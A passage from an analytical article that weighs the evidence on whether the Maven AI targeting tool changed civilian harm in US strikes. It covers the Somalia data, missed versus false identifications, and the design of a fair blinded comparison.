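It isn't clear how much US forces in Somalia used Maven. According to Lawfare, special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped them detect people and vehicles, though more than half its detections were wrong. Strikes from the months when it was disconnected can't be evidence for or against it.

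The way researchers collected the data may matter too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. This change in who collected the data came in the middle of the "after" period, and if the search for reports of harm became more thorough, that would look like a rise in harm. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that Airwars has attributed some other countries' operations to the United States. That criticism draws on a 2024 strike, when more foreign forces were active in Somalia, so it may have little bearing on the years around 2017.

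Shabibi acknowledges the main limits of the analysis, citing the rule changes and writing that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, fits the data, though the data don't show that Maven increased harm either.

The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply contains no figures. US Africa Command had earlier maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) contrasted this with the command's internal documents, which listed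 seven reports of attacks by US or allied forces that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. Two acknowledged deaths are far too few to compare the periods.

A similar analysis of recent strikes would be harder. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

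### What a fair comparison would need

The staffing comparison and the Somalia analysis both compare different cases from different periods. A fair test would give the same cases to staff with the tool and to similar staff without it. Otherwise, easier cases could make either group look better.

Both groups would also need the same information, in the form it normally arrives in. If one group gets last week's satellite images and the other gets images from seven years ago, the test would measure the effect of the images' age instead of the effect of AI. Judges should score the answers without knowing which group produced them, since a judge who expects AI to make strange mistakes may look harder for them.

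Finally, the test must count missed identifications as well as false ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 buildings are military:

| | Buildings called military | Correct | False identifications | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 120 | 95 | 25 | 5 |

Each group makes 30 errors, so their accuracy scores are the same. But the group with the tool wrongly labels two and a half times as many civilian buildings. Whether finding 15 more military buildings justifies this depends on the harm from each kind of error.

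A test must also check the decision that follows a detection. Shabibi describes a 2019 US raid in Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the attack was a deadly error, but a test of detection alone would record the case as a success.

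None of the main public evidence on military tools meets all four requirements.

| Evidence | Same cases | Same information | Blind scoring | Missed and false identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven staffing comparison | No | No | No accuracy scores | No |
| DASH-3 | Apparently | Same briefing, which one company reformatted | Not published | No, only whether plans were viable |
| West Point experiment | Yes | Yes | Not needed, because each picture had a known answer | Main results combine them |
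| Somalia analysis | No | No | No | No, only civilian harm |

The West Point experiment comes closest, but its advice was right or wrong at random, so it can't show whether a real tool would reduce people's errors. In the pathology experiment, a working AI model reduced the experts' typical error, but the experts weren't relying on a stale database.

Better records of real strikes would help. After a US strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student in February 2024, US Central Command first told Airwars that there was no indication anyone had used AI in choosing the target. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that an official had publicly linked to Maven. A log of which tools contributed to each strike would show whether AI was used and whether Maven was involved.

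Even with a log, armed forces could not simply compare recent strikes with and without AI. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), so there are hardly any strikes without it to compare. Analysts could instead replay old cases with and without AI, using only the information available at the time, where later evidence has established the truth. As with a test of a software update, they would need about 1,100 cases per group to detect a difference between error rates of 4% and 2%. At half an hour per case, ten analysts could finish one group in about a week and a half.
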